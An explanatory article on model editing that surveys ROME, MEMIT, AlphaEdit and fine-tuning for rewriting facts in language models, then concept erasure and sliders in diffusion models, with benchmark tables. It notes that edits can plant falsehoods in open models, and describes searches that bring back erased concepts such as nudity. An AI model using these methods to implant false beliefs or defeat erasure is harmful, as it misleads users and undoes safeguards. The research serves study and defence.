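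The original network still limits what an edit can do. Wang and colleagues gave the program ten pictures of cats with only the left ear warped, and the edited generator didn't learn the change. When they hid the right half of every picture during training, both ears changed shape. The generator seems to use much of the same machinery for the two ears, so one can't easily change without the other. When they tried to make the windows of houses hourglass-shaped, only a few windows changed. A star-shaped sticker they tried to add to cats' foreheads appeared in the right place but was blurry.

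## Can the same method change facts in a language model?

A good language model continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", so its weights must hold that fact in some form. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues set out to find such facts and overwrite them one at a time. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), uses the same update Bau had already used to rewrite rules in image generators. The harder part was working out what the keys and values are in a language model.

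The researchers describe a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle). They worked with two open models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion).

### Tracing a fact through the layers

To locate a fact, they used a technique called causal tracing, which runs the model on the same sentence many times. After one normal run, the program adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Each further run keeps the noise but restores one vector from the normal run, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carries the information the model needs:

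tracing effect = P(Seattle | noisy subject, one clean vector) − P(Seattle | noisy subject)

Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where restoring a vector helps. Meng and colleagues averaged the maps for 1,000 facts and found strong effects in two places. One was at the end of the prompt in the late layers, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was at the last token of the subject, in the early and middle layers. A GPT model reads from left to right, so its vector at "Needle" can't depend on the words "is in the city of", and anything the model recalls at that point is about the Space Needle in general.

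To test the role of the MLPs, the researchers restored a vector at the subject's last token but held the MLPs at that token to their noisy outputs. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers now had much less effect, while restoring one from higher layers worked almost as well as before. So the MLPs in the middle layers apparently add facts about the subject to a vector that identifies it, and attention then copies the relevant facts to the end of the prompt.

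### Writing the new fact

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, so ROME edits only one of them. They tried the edit at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. It generalised best at the last token of the subject, around the 18th layer, which fits the tracing map.

An MLP has two tables of weights with a non-linear function between them, and ROME treats the second table as the memory W. To change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in the model's memory, the method needs a key for the tower and a value for its new location.

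The key k\* is the vector that enters the second table at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". This vector varies a little with the preceding text, so the program places the name after each of 50 short random openings and averages the resulting vectors.

The value v\* has no such direct recipe. The program searches for it by gradient descent, trying out different vectors z in place of the MLP's output while all the weights stay fixed. It looks for the z that minimises

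−ln P(Rome | "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", z) + λ · KL(predictions with z ‖ original predictions)

The KL term, weighted by λ, uses a different prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is a", and penalises any change in how the model continues it. Without this term, the search could find a vector that produces "Rome" by making the model treat the tower as an Italian restaurant.

The program then estimates the key statistics C from Wikipedia text and writes the pair into W with the rank-one formula used for image generators. The user supplies one sentence, and the edit changes only one table of weights in one layer.

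### The Eiffel Tower moves to Rome

The edited GPT-J can also use the new fact to answer related questions. When Meng and colleagues asked it how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, it recommended a train to Rome and gave a journey time of 5 hours and 50 minutes. It put the tower across from the Vatican, with the Colosseum a few blocks away. The journey time is invented, and the researchers warn that an edited model will make up plausible details to go with its new fact.

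A prompt that doesn't name the tower gives a different result. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests mostly on GPT-2. After the edit, the model continued "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum". When "Paris" replaced "Rome" in the prompt, it continued with "Eiffel Tower", and in one case immediately added that the tower was in Rome.

We would expect this from the formula. The correction applies when a vector close to k\* enters the edited table, and the words "Eiffel Tower" produce that vector. A prompt that describes the tower without naming it produces a different key, so the table's output comes almost entirely from the old weights. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an edit works in only one direction, and that the reversed fact needs a separate edit.

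Other edits in the post failed in the same way. After an edit to make French Jeff Bezos's mother tongue, the model gave French whenever his name appeared, but Spanish for "the founder of Amazon". GPT-2 is a weak model, and might not have connected that phrase with Bezos before the edit either. An edit to where cheese comes from did not affect the French word "fromage", but it shifted the probabilities for "cheddar" and "feta", which presumably have keys closer to that of "cheese".

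Edits can also change a model's answers about unrelated facts. After an edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome, the model produced "Rome" when the prompt was a mention of the Louvre followed by a question about where Barack Obama was from.

### Scoring an edit

To measure all this on more than a few examples, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that a model initially finds improbable. They defined three scores that most later papers use in some form:

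- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one, on the sentence used for the edit.
- **Generalisation** is the same share on paraphrases, such as "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to".
- **Specificity** is the share of similar subjects, such as the Louvre, for which the true answer is still more probable than the new one.

These were the results, in percent, for single edits to GPT-2 XL in 2022, over 7,500 facts. MEND is an earlier method that trains a second network to predict the change in the weights.

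| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three. Fine-tuning without limits on weight changes also gave the new answer for similar subjects, while fine-tuning with limits failed on about half of the paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME with texts from the limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent.

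Efficacy is an easy test, because an edit passes if "Rome" is more probable than "Paris", even when a third word is more probable than both. The average gap between the two probabilities is more informative. After ROME's edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one by an average of 98 percentage points on the original sentence and 63 on paraphrases.

### Ten thousand facts at once

ROME was designed to edit one fact at a time. When applied repeatedly to GPT-J, it worked well for about 10 edits, but its performance was declining by 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once.

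ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value. MEMIT replaces this requirement with a compromise, and minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs:

Σ over old pairs ‖W k − v‖² + Σ over new pairs ‖W k − v‖²

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of V₁ are the new values, and R = V₁ − W₀K₁ is what the current weights get wrong about them. Setting the derivative to zero and subtracting the corresponding condition for the old pairs leaves Δ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ, so the change in the weights is

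Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In the small layer from the section on image generators, a rank-one edit made the key (1, 1) return exactly (1, 3), with a squared error of 3.2 on the old cases. MEMIT's formula makes the key return (1, 2.11) instead, but reduces the error on the old cases to about 1. Multiplying C by a constant shifts the balance between reaching the new value and preserving the old cases. A typical setting gives the old memories the weight of 15,000 keys.

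MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers, because many small changes do less damage than one large one. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8, where tracing had shown a role for the MLPs. The procedure has two stages:

1. For each fact, the program searches for the vector that the residual stream should contain after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer.
2. Starting at layer 3, it edits each layer to supply an equal share of the missing part. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After each layer, the program runs the model again, because every edit changes what the later layers receive.

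Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J. MEMIT achieved 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% generalisation and 73.7% specificity; the unedited model's specificity was 83.5%. ROME scored about 50% on all three, no better than chance. Fine-tuning reached 99.4% efficacy, but the score for text variety fell from 622 to 294, a sign that the model was mostly repeating itself. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, MEMIT scored slightly lower than on GPT-J.

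However, MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make the 10,000 edits, compared with 29 minutes for fine-tuning. Much of MEMIT's time was spent on searches that the program ran one after another but could have run in parallel.

### Staying out of the way of old facts

ROME and MEMIT are designed to limit damage to old facts, but they still allow some. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) was designed to prevent it entirely. An update Δ changes the layer's output for a key k by Δk. If Δk is zero for every old key, the layer's output for those keys doesn't change, however large the update is.

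Suppose all the old keys have three entries and the third is always zero. An update that responds only to the third entry can't affect any of them. If the new key is (1, 0, 1), the program ignores the first two entries and attaches the correction to the third. But if the new key is (1, 1, 0), its third entry is also zero, so this method can't store the new fact.

AlphaEdit finds the unused directions by collecting keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and decomposing C into its eigenvectors. A small eigenvalue means the old keys have little component along the corresponding eigenvector. AlphaEdit builds a matrix P that keeps the directions with small eigenvalues and removes all others, so ΔP changes almost nothing for the old keys. It then solves for the update within that space, with an extra penalty for disturbing facts from earlier edits. This takes one more line of code than MEMIT.

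Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 facts, one batch after another, in Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

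AlphaEdit scored far higher than MEMIT on Llama 3. On GPT-J, MEMIT scored within a point or two of AlphaEdit in efficacy and generalisation, so MEMIT's failure depends on the model as well as the number of edits.

The method greatly reduces the damage, but specificity still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, which means the model got about a quarter fewer similar subjects right. Fang and colleagues prove that their edits leave preserved knowledge unchanged, but the proof applies only to keys that lie entirely outside the directions in P. In practice, eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so the program treats anything up to 0.01 as zero, and a sample of Wikipedia facts can't include every fact in the model.

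### Does it help to know where a fact is?

Tracing is part of the case for ROME. If tracing finds the layer that holds a fact, that should be the best layer to edit. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, edited each layer with ROME, and compared the tracing effect with the success of the edit.

The tracing effect and editing success were practically unrelated. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet editing within that range still worked.

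ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. But they got the same result with paraphrases and similar subjects, with GPT-2 XL, and with other ways of locating and editing a fact. They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject. Even in the most favourable of these, tracing explained only another 3% of the variation.

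They don't conclude that tracing is useless. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. Meng, Bau and colleagues add on the project's web page, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, that editing attention at the end of the prompt changed the answer to the original sentence but failed completely on paraphrases. So tracing was a good guide to which part of the computation to edit, but it didn't reliably show which layer to edit for a particular fact.

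Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to do so. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. The inventors of ROME had conjectured something similar, but on this account a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The habit of locating before intervening has nonetheless survived, as in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to use knowledge of a model's internals.

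### One fact has many consequences

Editing one fact in a language model should also change the facts that follow from it. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also say that the tower is in Italy and that a visitor needs to know some Italian. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such consequences ripple effects and introduces RippleEdits, a set of questions that tests for them. The leading editing methods often failed to produce consistent changes. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), models did worst on questions that need two steps, such as naming the mayor of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and in other tests performance fell further with three or four steps.

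Each consequence of an edit is itself a fact, and MEMIT can write thousands of facts at once, but somebody has to list them first. *ChainEdit* (2025) tries to do this with logical rules, and describes this kind of generalisation as the hardest category of ripple effect. Any list will always be incomplete because new facts combine with everything else the model has learned. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to another city, for example, the walking time from there to the Louvre changes too, but nobody is likely to have put that on the list.

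The best method on RippleEdits put the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights, and left the model to work out what followed. If the prompt includes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", the model can combine that sentence with the rest of the question. After a weight edit, the new fact enters the computation only when the tower's name appears in the prompt or in text the model has generated.

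### What repeated edits do to a model

Facts keep changing, so a company that relied on editing would have to edit the same model for years. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-J one fact after another. The model gradually lost earlier edits and other facts, and then it collapsed. With ROME, a single bad edit could set off the collapse. MEMIT was more robust and declined slowly for much longer, but some of its edits failed even before the collapse.

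AlphaEdit was a response to this problem, and Suresh and Hariharan (2026) tested how well it works in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They closely reproduced the main scores, with an efficacy of 99.3% and a specificity of 69.0% on Llama 3. But their score for how well the model's free text fits the new fact was only 3.4, while the original paper reports 32.4. They leave open whether this discrepancy is an error.

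In a run of 10,000 edits, the model was stable up to 3,000, as in the original paper, and deteriorated after about 5,000. This is plausible because the number of unused directions is limited and every batch of new facts takes up some of them. After large numbers of edits, models also did worse on tests that editing papers seldom include, which covered general questions about language and everyday situations and whether a model refuses the right requests.

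AlphaEdit's advantage was also uneven on newer models. On the smallest Llama 3.2 model, which has a billion weights, specificity fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. Suresh and Hariharan attribute the unevenness to differences in model design, since the editing code is written for a particular arrangement of weight tables and way of finding the subject's tokens.

A newer method, RLSEdit, may remain stable through more edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports stable results for 10,000 edits on Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. RLSEdit penalises drift from the original weights instead of requiring new facts to be exact and old ones to stay untouched. Each new edit takes the same amount of computation, however many came before. The results come from the method's own developers and cover only models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Ten thousand is also far fewer than the number of facts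 in an encyclopedia that change every year.

### A fairer exam

The high scores so far all depend on comparing probabilities or checking tokens under favourable conditions. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edits the way people usually test question answering. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard sets and kept those that a model got wrong. For each one, they edited the right answer into a fresh copy of the original model and asked the question again.

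For Llama 2, six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% on the usual tests. The table shows both kinds of score on the same questions for Llama 3, in percent. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and GRACE and WISE store new facts in added memory modules.

| Method | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.0 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 |
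| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 |

Scores on CounterFact and another older set also dropped sharply under the new test, so the new questions were only slightly harder than the old ones. Most of the gap came from two practices in the old test. One is teacher forcing, in which the program feeds the model each correct token before the model predicts the next one. If the right answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola", a model that would have started with the wrong name is still given "Horacio", and gets partial credit if it then predicts "Coppola".

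The other habit is to cut off the model's output at the length of the right answer. If the model writes "Horacio Coppola" and then continues with a different husband, the old test doesn't count the mistake. GRACE and WISE lost most of their marks this way. GRACE was also sensitive to the wording around the question. Putting an instruction before the question cut GRACE's score on Llama 3 from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with the old, lenient marking.

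The 38.5% average understates how well ROME and MEMIT did, because it includes GRACE's 1.2%. On Llama 2, ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. Correcting more than half of a model's errors, one at a time, is useful, though far below the near-perfect scores in earlier papers. But when Yang and colleagues edited facts in sequence, the average success rate fell to about 10% after only 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit was not among the six methods, and its high scores come from the older kind of test, so they don't show how well it would do on this one.

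### Was fine-tuning ever that bad?

Papers on editing usually include fine-tuning as a baseline, and it usually does much worse than the other methods. Some of those results reflect how the researchers ran fine-tuning more than the method itself. An early hint of this came from the MEMIT paper, where plain fine-tuning on a set of 10,000 true facts got 69.6% of the edited answers right, compared with 21.0% for ROME and 19.4% for MEND. Meng and colleagues thought the likely reason was that fine-tuning learned all the facts together in a single run.

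*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) made two small changes to the usual procedure, including computing the loss only on the words of the new answer so that training didn't also push the model to reproduce the question. With these changes, fine-tuning matched or beat specialised editors at changing many facts, and did respectably on single facts.

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) goes further and argues that fine-tuning's poor reputation comes from flawed implementations. The paper corrects these flaws and tests which parts of the network are best to train. It reports that the resulting method, LocFT-BF, clearly outperforms the leading editing methods, works on models with up to 72 billion weights, and handles 100,000 edits. The largest tests of MEMIT and RLSEdit used a tenth as many.

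This claim again comes from the method's own developers, and somebody should repeat the test, as Suresh and Hariharan did for AlphaEdit. But the results of Yang and colleagues give it some independent support. In their realistic test of single edits, fine-tuning one part of the network slightly outperformed ROME on Llama 2 (61.1% to 58.5%) and Mistral (56.2% to 55.5%), though it did clearly worse on Llama 3. LocFT-BF keeps the editing papers' idea of changing only a chosen part of the network, but it chooses that part by trying different places instead of tracing where facts are stored.

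### Editing, looking things up or training again

Someone who wants a chatbot to know that Swaziland is now called Eswatini has two other options. A program can retrieve an up-to-date article and put it into the prompt, or the developer can train the model further on recent text.

Retrieval is the better choice for facts that change often. RippleEdits didn't test a full retrieval system, but its best method put the new fact in the prompt, as such a system would. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, so it avoids the damage from repeated edits, and correcting a mistake means correcting a document. However, a retrieval system must first find the right document, whereas RippleEdits supplied the fact. Longer prompts also take more compute to process.

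Further training is better suited to large updates. Ordinary text about Eswatini mentions the country in many ways, including in sentences that end with its name or state the consequences of the change. An editor would need a separate entry for each. If LocFT-BF works as its developers report, careful fine-tuning can also handle a plain list of facts.

Editing therefore has a smaller role than the 2022 scores suggested. It can correct a few facts in a model that has to run without access to documents, provided that people refer to the subject by name. An edit also changes the answer for everyone who uses those weights, whereas a steering vector can be switched off for the next prompt. Because the edit is permanent, someone could insert a falsehood into an open model and pass it on, a risk Meng and colleagues warn about in both papers.

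Editing is also a scientific instrument, and Meng and colleagues describe ROME as one rather than as a practical way to update models on a large scale. It showed that using a single sentence about the Eiffel Tower to change one table of weights can alter what a model writes about travel, neighbouring buildings and directions.

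## How can a concept be removed from an image diffusion model, or turned up and down?

Sometimes the unwanted thing is common in the training data. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and a detector found exposed body parts in 796 images. The model also imitates living artists. Thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by a particular artist. The artists' own work averaged 3.85, the model's imitations 3.21, and real work by similar artists 3.16. Some artists had already sued the makers of Stable Diffusion. Trademarks and copyrighted characters raise similar concerns, and recent removal tests include the ASICS logo and Pikachu.

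A company can filter the output of a model it runs on its own servers, but users can switch the filter off once the weights are public. Removing the unwanted pictures from the training data means training the model again, which took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0. That model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on the same prompts. Concept erasure instead changes the weights of a model that has already been trained.

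### Guidance in reverse

Ordinary guidance pushes a picture towards its prompt. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, trains the model to do the opposite whenever the prompt names the unwanted concept c. The training target is

ε_new(z, c) ← ε(z) − η · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Here z is a noisy image, ε is the noise that a frozen copy of the original model predicts, ε_new is the noise that the model being trained predicts, and η is the strength of the erasure. The equation is the guidance formula with w = −(1 + η).

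Training needs only the name of the concept. At each of the 1,000 steps, the model in training partly denoises a picture for the prompt c. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that picture with and without the prompt, and the program combines the two predictions into a target. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error from that target.

If everything worked perfectly, the edited model would respond to the prompt with the distribution

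p(x) / p(c | x)^η, rescaled to sum to one.

In the earlier example, the caption "unlit lamp" multiplied the odds of an unlit lamp by ten. Erasing that phrase with η = 1 would divide the odds by ten instead, so about 1% of requests for an unlit lamp would produce one, compared with 53% before. The target covers only prompts that name the concept.

The effect of removing a concept also depends on which weights are trained. Cross-attention layers let the prompt influence the image, while the other layers help to draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which suits removing a style that prompts request by the artist's name. ESD-u trains the other layers of the denoising network, which suits removing nudity, since it can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

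ESD-x lowered the average rating of the imitations from 3.21 to 1.12. Putting the artist's name in a negative prompt, which steers the picture away from it during generation, lowered the rating only to 2.22. For nudity, ESD-u cut the 796 images to 134. Higher strengths removed more, but did more damage to pictures of ordinary objects:

| Strength η | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
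|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Whole classes of object were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten of them one at a time and used a classifier to check the pictures. On average, it recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%, but accuracy on the other nine objects fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. The classifier still recognised churches in 54.2% of pictures after they were erased, because the edit sometimes removed the crosses and left the building. Erasing the French horn worked almost every time, but it reduced accuracy on the other objects to 49.4%.

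### Redirecting a word

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) edits a model's weights with a formula instead of training. In a cross-attention layer, two tables of weights convert each word's text vector into a key and a value. The key determines which parts of the picture respond to the word, and the value determines what the word contributes there. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes both tables so that, for example, an artist's name gets the key and value that "art" had before the edit.

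For each table, the designer supplies a list E of concepts to edit and a list P of concepts to preserve. The method then finds the W that minimises

Σ over E ‖W c − v\*‖² + Σ over P ‖W c − W₀ c‖²

where c is a concept's text vector, W₀ is the old table and v\* = W₀c\* is the old output for the replacement concept. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = (Σ_E v\*cᵀ + Σ_P W₀ccᵀ) (Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ)⁻¹

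This has the same form as MEMIT's formula for editing facts, except that the designer chooses what to preserve. The inverse exists only if the listed vectors cover every direction. In *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds on UCE, the objective has a third term that guarantees the inverse exists.

Suppose text vectors have two entries and W₀ is the identity matrix. The artist to erase is (1, 0) and "art" is (0, 1). Redirecting the artist to "art" while preserving "art" gives W = [[0, 0], [1, 1]], which does both exactly. But W also changes the vector of a second artist, who was neither erased nor preserved, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4). This is a multiple of the vector for "art", so nothing specific to the second artist is left in its direction. Preserving the second artist too would protect some of that artist's style but make the first erasure less complete. Real text vectors have hundreds of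 entries, so different artists' vectors can overlap less.

The edit takes less than a minute. Gandikota and colleagues erased between 1 and 1,000 artists from a list of 1,000 and preserved the rest. They measured FID and the CLIP score, which uses a separate network, CLIP, to rate how well pictures match their prompts (higher is better).

| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 |
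| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

They suggest that a model needs some minimum number of artists to draw well. Their test can't establish this, because the list of preserved artists shrinks as the list of erased artists grows.

On the ten object classes, UCE did better than ESD-u. The erased object appeared in 2.6% of pictures, and accuracy on the others was 79.8%, although the preserved list was empty. It was weaker on nudity, with a reduction of 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. (The ESD paper reports 83% for the same setting on the same set of prompts, so these percentages depend on the details of the test.)

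UCE can also change proportions, as the designer who wanted half of all bedrooms dark would need. Only 6% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of a "CEO" showed a woman. To change this, UCE sets the profession's target to its old output plus adjustable amounts of the outputs for words such as "female". It then generates test pictures, measures the ratio and adjusts the amounts until the split is nearly even. Across 35 professions, the average imbalance fell from roughly 5:1 to about 3:2. Bias can also come from a combination of words. "Person" produced men half the time, but "successful person" produced them 88% of the time.

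### A dial instead of a switch

Erasure is permanent, but an illustrator may want someone to look slightly older in one picture and much older in the next. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, left the original weights W₀ alone and trained a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + αBA

BA, called a LoRA adaptor, is a low-rank change like the ones that reshaped cats' ears. The user sets the multiplier α when generating a picture. Zero gives the original model, a larger value gives a stronger effect, and a negative value reverses it.

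The training target for an age slider is

ε_new(z, person) ← ε(z, person) + η · [ε(z, old person) − ε(z, young person)]

Using only one pair of prompts can cause unwanted changes, because "old person" may also suggest a particular race or gender. The program therefore repeats the comparison for several groups, such as old and young Asian people, and adds up the differences. With this precaution, the age slider changed a person's apparent race or gender in 10% of pictures, compared with 36% without it. When the precaution was kept but the low-rank limit was removed, the slider did so in 19% of pictures.

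A slider can also be trained on pairs of pictures. One trained on faces with small and large eyes enlarged the eyes smoothly, up to 2.75 times their average area. Gandikota and colleagues used the same approach to copy controls from StyleGAN, the kind of GAN with the lamp channel, into a diffusion model. They changed one number in the GAN and trained a slider on the before-and-after pictures. Similarly, *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) describes one small adaptor, trained on very little data, that switches the lights in a scene on or off depending on the sign of its multiplier.

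Some sliders improve pictures overall. Raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, a larger version of the model, and in 22% of 150 made with a slider for realistic hands. A general "repair" slider made pictures look more realistic in 80% of comparisons. But moving the slider the other way, towards pictures that people thought looked worse, improved the FID, the usual measure of how closely generated pictures match the distribution of real ones.

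Users can combine sliders, and Gandikota and colleagues show examples with as many as 50 at once. The descriptions behind these sliders total far more than the 77 tokens that the model accepts in a prompt. To preserve a picture's composition, the researchers switched a slider on only after the first few denoising steps, which also weakened its effect. A later method, *FreeSliders* (2025), needs no training and also works for audio and video.

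### Sliders nobody asked for

All these sliders require someone to know what to vary. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, let the model's own variety determine the sliders. Their program generates about 5,000 pictures for one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and converts each into a vector with CLIP. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. For each direction v, it trains a small adaptor to minimise

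1 − cos(Δ, v)

where Δ is the change that the adaptor makes to a picture's CLIP vector. Finding 64 directions takes just under two hours on one graphics card.

The main test used a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that generates an image in four steps but tends to produce similar images for the same prompt. People compared grids of its ordinary images with grids made by turning on three random sliders per image, and found the slider images more diverse in 72% of cases. With a general set of 64 sliders, the fast model's FID improved from 15.52 to 12.12, close to the slower original's 11.72. For artistic styles, ten of these sliders covered the range as well as 64 made from written descriptions.

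The method finds only variations that the model already produces and CLIP can detect. Common subjects have more directions to find. The 50th direction for "person" had about as much variation as the 20th for "waterfalls". If only a few of the 5,000 bedroom images showed an unlit lamp, that difference would probably be too small to get its own slider.

### Is an erased concept gone?

Several groups have made edited models produce the concepts they were supposed to have lost, usually without changing any weights. Their results disprove Gandikota and colleagues' earlier claim, in the ESD paper, that nobody could get around the erasure even with access to the weights.

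Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, explain this by distinguishing two kinds of erasure. (Their colleagues include Gandikota and Bau, who helped to invent ESD.) In avoidance, the edit steers generation away from the concept, but the model can still draw it. In destruction, the edit makes the model unlikely to draw the concept by any route. UCE changes only how the network reads the prompt, so redirecting "garbage truck" to something else leaves the layers that draw garbage trucks unchanged.

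Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects and three artistic styles. The table shows how often (in percent) a classifier recognised the concept, first with an ordinary prompt and then after a search for unusual inputs that bring it back. The last column shows accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | After a search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
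| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods seem to work. The search reveals a difference between the first four and the last three, and the more resistant methods do more damage elsewhere. Like UCE, RECE uses a formula, but it also repeatedly looks for text vectors that would restore the concept and removes them. STEREO searches for inputs that would restore the concept and trains the model against them. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the concept, while the task-vector method trains it to draw more of the concept and then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

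Bringing back a picture of an erased concept doesn't by itself prove that the model still had the knowledge, since a long enough search might assemble the concept from other things the model can draw. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem in another test, which gave the model no extra information about the concept. They changed only the randomness of the sampling process and kept the best of several pictures. The concept returned in 22% of cases for UCE, 28% for ESD-u, 31% for ESD-x and 1% for STEREO.

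Resistance to one test doesn't guarantee resistance to another. When the original model did the first five of the 50 steps and the STEREO model finished the picture, the concept appeared in 3% of pictures. When the original model did the first ten, it appeared in 21%, though by then the unfinished picture may already contain much of the concept.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, found that whether an erased concept can be brought back also depends on the concept. They tried to bring concepts back by changing the edited models' activations, using information from the original model, without changing the prompts or weights. Across six erasure methods and 13 concepts, objects and nudity returned most often. After erasure with UCE, a detector found cats in 76% of pictures, nudity in 59% and the ASICS logo in 27%. Monet's style never returned, and Van Gogh's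 returned in at most 15% of pictures with any method. Random activation changes of the same size usually did not bring the concepts back.

These figures come from the better of two settings, and some of the pictures the detector counted contained only a texture or a part of the object. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the edited model may have taken the concept from the information they supplied. Anyone who can run this test already has the original model, so the test is better evidence of what the edit did inside the network than of the risk from ordinary users.

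### What stronger erasure costs

Several newer methods claim to erase thoroughly without much damage. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) introduces one called CeFlune and compares it with others on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Erasure rate | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 14.2% | 25.75 |
| CeFlune | 96.8% | 24.57 |
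| STEREO | 96.3% | 24.74 |
| SAeUron | 100% | 14.07 |

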